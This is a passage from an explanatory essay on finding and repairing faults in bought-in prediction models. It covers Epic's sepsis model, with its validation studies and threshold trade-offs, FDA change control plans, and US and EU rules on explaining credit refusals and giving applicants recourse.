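Referral produces fewer errors than retraining only if reviewers misread fewer than 3.1% of the photographs (42.5 of 1,350). If they misread 5%, referral does no better than covering the stamps. The company should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy before relying on them. At three minutes a photograph, the review would also take nearly 68 hours. If retraining raised the error rate on unstamped photographs from 5% to 6%, the total number of errors would be 590, more than with either repair the company can make itself.

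The company can start covering stamps and report the fault to the provider this week. The report should include the model version, the pairs of photographs with and without a stamp, and the error counts, because the provider probably has none of these. When a retrained version arrives, the company should repeat the paste test and then test whether covering the stamps still helps.

After a repair, one group can still have a higher error rate than the rest, and the overall rate may not show it. With the stamps covered, the model still misreads 75 of the 1,000 stamped photographs, or 7.5%, compared with 5% of the others. Before choosing a repair, the company should set the highest error rate it will accept for any group. If no available repair meets that limit, it should stop using the model for that group and have people decide those cases. If it can't identify the group reliably, it should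 stop using the model for all cases.

The table applies the same reasoning to other faults. Rules on approved devices can rule out some of these changes in medicine.

| Fault | Access | Explanation or test | Repair | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong training labels | Data and training code | Influence scores, then a person checks the top examples | Relabel and retrain | Repair |
| Misleading feature in the training data | Data and training code | Error rates by group, paste test, data attribution | Add balancing examples and retrain | Repair |
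| The same | Weights, but not the original data | Paste test, gradient attributions | Fine-tune or refit the last layer on balanced examples | Repair |
| The same | Queries and own service | Paste test | Cover the feature or refer cases to a person | Repair, and report to the provider |
| Behaviour added by the company's own fine-tuning | Tuning data and original model | Same question to both models, then tuning without the suspect examples | Remove the examples and tune again | Repair |
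| Damaged or wrong weights | Model file | Compare its hash with the stored one | Restore the right file | Repair |
| The same | Queries only | Repeat stored test questions | None within reach | Report to the provider, and stop if errors are serious |
| Outdated document or faulty prompt | Own service | Replace the text and ask again | Correct the text | Repair |
| Provider's filter blocks good answers | Queries only | Delete words until the answer appears | None within reach | Report to the provider |
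| Inputs unlike the training data | Queries and own service | Error rate on a sample that people have checked | Refer unfamiliar inputs to a person | Repair, or stop if most inputs are unfamiliar |
| Wrong decision about oneself | A letter | Counterfactual explanation from the deployer | Correct the record and ask for a review | Report to the deployer |
| Serious errors with no known cause | Any | No test has identified the affected cases | None that anyone can verify | Stop, and report to the provider |

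## Explaining bought-in models in hospitals and lending

A hospital or lender that buys a prediction model usually can't see the training data or change the weights, but its staff still have to answer for what they do with the output. They do have evidence that the vendor often lacks, namely records of which patients later fell ill or which borrowers repaid.

### What one hospital's records revealed

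Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. In 2018, Epic, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was the same kind of formula as the invented credit model, so anyone with the coefficients could have read it, but Epic kept it proprietary.

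Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic's internal documentation gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

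*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. The comparison required only the scores and the patients' records.

Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order can look accurate in a test without telling the doctor anything new.

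The hospital's records could show how often the model's alerts gave staff new information. At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis. In all but 183 of those 843, the patient received antibiotics in time. That is about 38 flagged stays for each one in which sepsis treatment was late. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, although Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that 60% of those patients got timely antibiotics.

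A model with a poor AUROC may still help patients. After one hospital adopted such a model, the death rate among high-scoring patients who had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. But this before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's effect from other changes at the hospital.

Results also differed from place to place, so a buyer can't work out its own error rate from a vendor's average. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model at the same threshold in two county emergency departments. Within a six-hour window, it flagged 14.7% of sepsis cases and correctly gave no alert for 95.3% of patients without sepsis. A comparison of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model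 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

### Moving the alert threshold

The Michigan hospital could not retrain the model, but it could choose the threshold. It used a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. There were false alarms in 6,128 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis.

We can estimate the effect of other thresholds from these figures by assuming that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width. The assumption is reasonable here because curves that reproduce the results at a threshold of 6 have an AUROC of 0.64, close to the 0.63 that Wong and colleagues measured.

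| Alert rule | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold that halves the false alarms (estimate) | 500 | 2,050 | 3,060 |
| Threshold of 6 | 843 | 1,709 | 6,128 |
| Lower threshold that catches 60% of cases (estimate) | 1,530 | 1,020 | 14,280 |
| Alert for every patient | 2,552 | 0 | 35,903 |

Lowering the threshold to catch 60% of cases would find about 690 more and add about 8,150 false alarms, or 12 for each extra case. Raising it would spare staff about nine false alarms for each additional case missed. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a delay does, which the hospital can judge better than the vendor. No threshold will make a model with an AUROC of 0.63 good at both catching cases and avoiding false alarms.

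### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022 that fixed the main faults of the first. Hospitals can also have its parameters updated using data from their own past patients, so they are no longer limited to changing the threshold. Epic reports that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new model by August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the new model locally. The new model outperformed the old one at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86 was about right this time.

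The AUROC doesn't show that the same score can mean different things at different hospitals, even after local tuning. To catch 60% of the cases that the model could score, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

The other is that the model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues left out patients who became septic before the model could score them. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of all sepsis cases that the model caught:

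| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% of scored cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

Michigan could improve its 42% without touching the model, by running blood counts sooner.

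The accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct alert. The figures above count the model as correct if its score passed the threshold at any time before sepsis began, but a nurse who sees an alert wants to know whether the patient will become septic soon. When Wong and colleagues counted each score separately and looked four hours ahead, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case. The AUROC also fell, to between 0.75 and 0.86. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many published evaluations of such models count patients instead of separate scores. A hospital should therefore check which method produced a figure before relying on it.

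A hospital can check its own figures with a small study. With 100 sepsis cases, an estimate that the model catches 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Michigan recorded that many scored cases every nine days. The best time to collect cases is while the model runs silently, before anyone sees its alerts. Once staff respond to alerts by ordering tests and antibiotics, those orders can count towards the definition of sepsis and make the model look more accurate than it is.

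These checks help a nurse judge how far to trust an alert, but they don't show why a particular patient triggered one. To explain an alert, the hospital needs to know the inputs and how they affected the score. It can get this information only from the vendor or, if the software allows them, from test queries.

### Updating an approved medical device

Some hospital software counts as a medical device and needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker may have to apply again before changing the device significantly, which slows down repairs. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get certain changes authorised in advance. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application, and the maker can then carry out those changes without applying again.

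According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a predetermined change control plan contains a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA first issued this guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

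Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays. Its plan allows it to retrain the model on images from new scanners, provided that the new version still finds at least 90% of fractures in a fixed test set and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy images. If a hospital reports that the software misses fractures on a new scanner, the company can retrain the model, test it and release the update if it passes. But if the hospital wants the software to read children's X-rays and the plan covers only adults, the plan doesn't allow that change.

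The hospital can't use the plan to change the software, but it should still ask the maker what the plan allows, to learn which faults the maker can correct quickly. It should also ask for notice of each update, because an update that passes the maker's test can still raise the error rate at one hospital. After each update, the hospital needs to repeat its local check and reconsider its threshold.

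### Disclosure of facts about training data

US hospitals can also get some information about how a vendor built its model. ASTP/ONC, the federal office that certifies health record software, requires developers who supply predictive tools with certified software to disclose "source attributes". These attributes cover how developers built, trained and validated the tool, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification*. Healthcare Dive lists other items from the original rule, including how to use a tool, its known risks, and how its developer maintains and updates it.

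These disclosures can help a hospital decide what to test. For example, if a vendor trained a sepsis model on patients from community hospitals, a cancer centre should test the model on its own patients before relying on the alerts. But the hospital would have to notice for itself that the reported accuracy could be misleading if the vendor defined the outcome as "sepsis, as recorded in billing data".

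These "model card" requirements may not last. ASTP/ONC's proposed rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), published on December 29, 2025, would remove them completely. Comments closed on February 27, 2026, and the rule was still a proposal in August 2026. Drummond Group, which tests software for certification, advises developers not to remove the disclosures before a final rule. A hospital that relies on the disclosures should copy them now and require them in its next contract.

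### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require US lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused. The reasons must be specific, and a lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score (text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*).

*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets a standard close to faithfulness. The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a rule refused the applicant automatically, the lender must disclose the factor that triggered it. If the lender combines a score with a person's judgment, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. A lender whose hidden postcode filter refused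 an application would therefore violate this standard by blaming missed payments.

Buying the score from a vendor makes this harder. A credit bureau may supply up to four or five key factors that lowered an applicant's credit score, and another law requires the lender to pass them on. According to the CFPB commentary, these factors don't satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. They explain the credit score, but the lender may have refused the applicant because of her income. The lender also can't tick the nearest reason on a standard form. In an example from the rule's appendix, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender that considers only bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

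The commentary accepts several ways to choose the main reasons. Suppose a vendor's model calculates

score = 0.4 × income in thousands − 6 × missed payments

and the lender approves applicants who score at least 10. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and two missed payments gets 16 points for income and −12 for missed payments, a total of 4.

One accepted method compares her points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. If that group averages 37,000 in income and 0.8 missed payments, its average points are 14.8 and −4.8. She is 1.2 points above the group on income and 7.2 below on missed payments, so the reason is missed payments. Another accepted method compares her with all applicants. If they average 60,000 in income and one missed payment, their average points are 24 and −6. She is 8 points below them on income and 6 below on missed payments, so income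 becomes the first reason. A letter based on either method would be lawful. For a simple formula like this, these differences equal Shapley values, which depend on the reference group in the same way.

A lawful reason may also be of little use to the applicant. The commentary lets a lender give "length of residence" as the reason without explaining how or why it counted against her. In the refused-loan case, the lender's form had turned a blank address field into a zero. "Length of residence" would have been an accurate reason for that refusal, but the applicant could have read it without realising that the lender had the wrong figure.

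### What US supervisors now check

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) described examinations of car-loan companies whose models sometimes used more than a thousand input variables. The companies had not checked whether their method for selecting reasons gave accurate results. Examiners told them to test it.

The examiners relied on two CFPB circulars about refusals, both of which the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. One had explained that lenders remain responsible for the reasons for a refusal even when a third party supplies the model, according to Federal Financial Analytics' *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*. The withdrawal didn't change the Act, Regulation B or the commentary, which contain no exception for bought-in scores.

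The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. The duty to give reasons isn't among the three subjects of the amendments listed in Compliance Alliance's *Final Rule* (2026). Under the best-known change, the CFPB takes the position that the Act doesn't make lenders liable for disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency's examiners had already stopped looking for disparate impact and were looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. In the January 2025 examinations, by contrast, CFPB staff built alternative versions of lenders' models and found that most could probably have reduced the gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy.

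Bank regulators replaced their guidance on models in the same month. They rescinded the main 2011 guidance and a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, among other documents, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance still covers the validation of vendors' products, according to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

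A lender therefore has the same duty as before but less official help in meeting it, and perhaps less chance that an examiner will check. If the vendor provides a test account, the lender can test the reasons it gives applicants by submitting altered applications. For each of 200 refused applications, it replaces the value of the factor listed first in the refusal letter with the average for approved applicants and records how much the score rises. It then does the same for a factor not listed in the letter. If the second change often raises the score more than the first, the lender is giving the wrong reasons. If the vendor won't allow altered applications, the lender has to ask for each factor's contribution to each score and for evidence that the vendor has tested those figures.

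### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. This right can also apply to the vendor. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

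In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025, the Court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the check worked, and Dun & Bradstreet withheld details as a trade secret.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

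If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. This gives the authority or court a chance to compare the explanation with the calculation behind it. A member state can't settle the matter in advance with a law that generally puts trade secrets first.

Even a simple explanation can reveal part of a formula. If the vendor of the scoring model above tells the applicant that one fewer missed payment or 15,000 more income would have been enough, she can work out that a missed payment lowers her score by as much as 15,000 of income raises it. A vendor therefore has reason to ask the authority to review a particular disclosure, but this doesn't justify refusing all explanations.

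Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision a separate right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the decision's main elements and the part a high-risk AI system played in it. The right covers credit scoring, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It could help a loan applicant when an employee of the lender makes the final decision, because the GDPR right may not apply in that case.

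It is less clear when this right takes effect. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, and it isn't part of the chapter on high-risk systems, which the Digital Omnibus postponed. But that chapter contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and those rules don't apply to credit scoring until December 2, 2027. An applicant who needs an explanation before then should rely on the GDPR if she can.

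### Recourse for the applicant

An explanation gives an applicant recourse if it identifies changes that she can make and that would reverse the decision. A counterfactual search may find changes that would reverse the decision but that she can't make. The applicant with a score of 4 needs 6 more points. With one missed payment instead of two, she would score 16 − 6 = 10. With 15,000 more income, she would score 22 − 12 = 10. Either change would get her approved if she could make it.

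She probably can't raise her income by 37.5%. She also can't remove a missed payment from her record unless the record is wrong. But if the lender counts only missed payments from the past two years and the older one was 20 months ago, she can wait four months, make every payment on time and apply again. To give her that advice, the lender has to know the dates of her missed payments and its own counting rule, which aren't in the formula.

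One change can also cause another. The invented credit model from earlier gives points for years in the current job. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job to raise her income would lose those points, so the lender should rescore the whole application instead of changing income alone.

Advice can go out of date before she has followed it. Suppose the lender raises the bar from 10 to 12 while she is waiting. Her score rises to 10 as predicted, but the lender refuses her again. She would also have been refused with the extra 15,000 of income. From her original position, she would have needed 20,000 more income, or one fewer missed payment and 5,000 more income. The vendor can cause the same problem by updating the model. If the new version deducts 7 points for each missed payment instead of 6, an applicant with one missed payment and an income of 40,000 scores 9 and fails even at the old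 bar.

The lender could guard against this by basing its advice on a score of 12 from the start. But if the bar then stayed at 10, some applicants would spend months earning an extra 5,000 that they didn't need. A fairer solution is to promise an applicant that she will be judged by the old bar for six months if she makes the stated change. The lender can promise this because it sets the bar, but it can promise to use the old model only if its contract gives it continued access to that version.

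Neither US nor EU law clearly requires lenders to give rejected applicants useful advice on how to get approved. A US lender can comply by giving "missed payments" as its reason, and an EU lender may be able to comply by describing a change that the applicant can't make. A lender that wants to be useful should tell applicants which changes are within their control, when they can reapply, and whether it will still apply the same approval standard.
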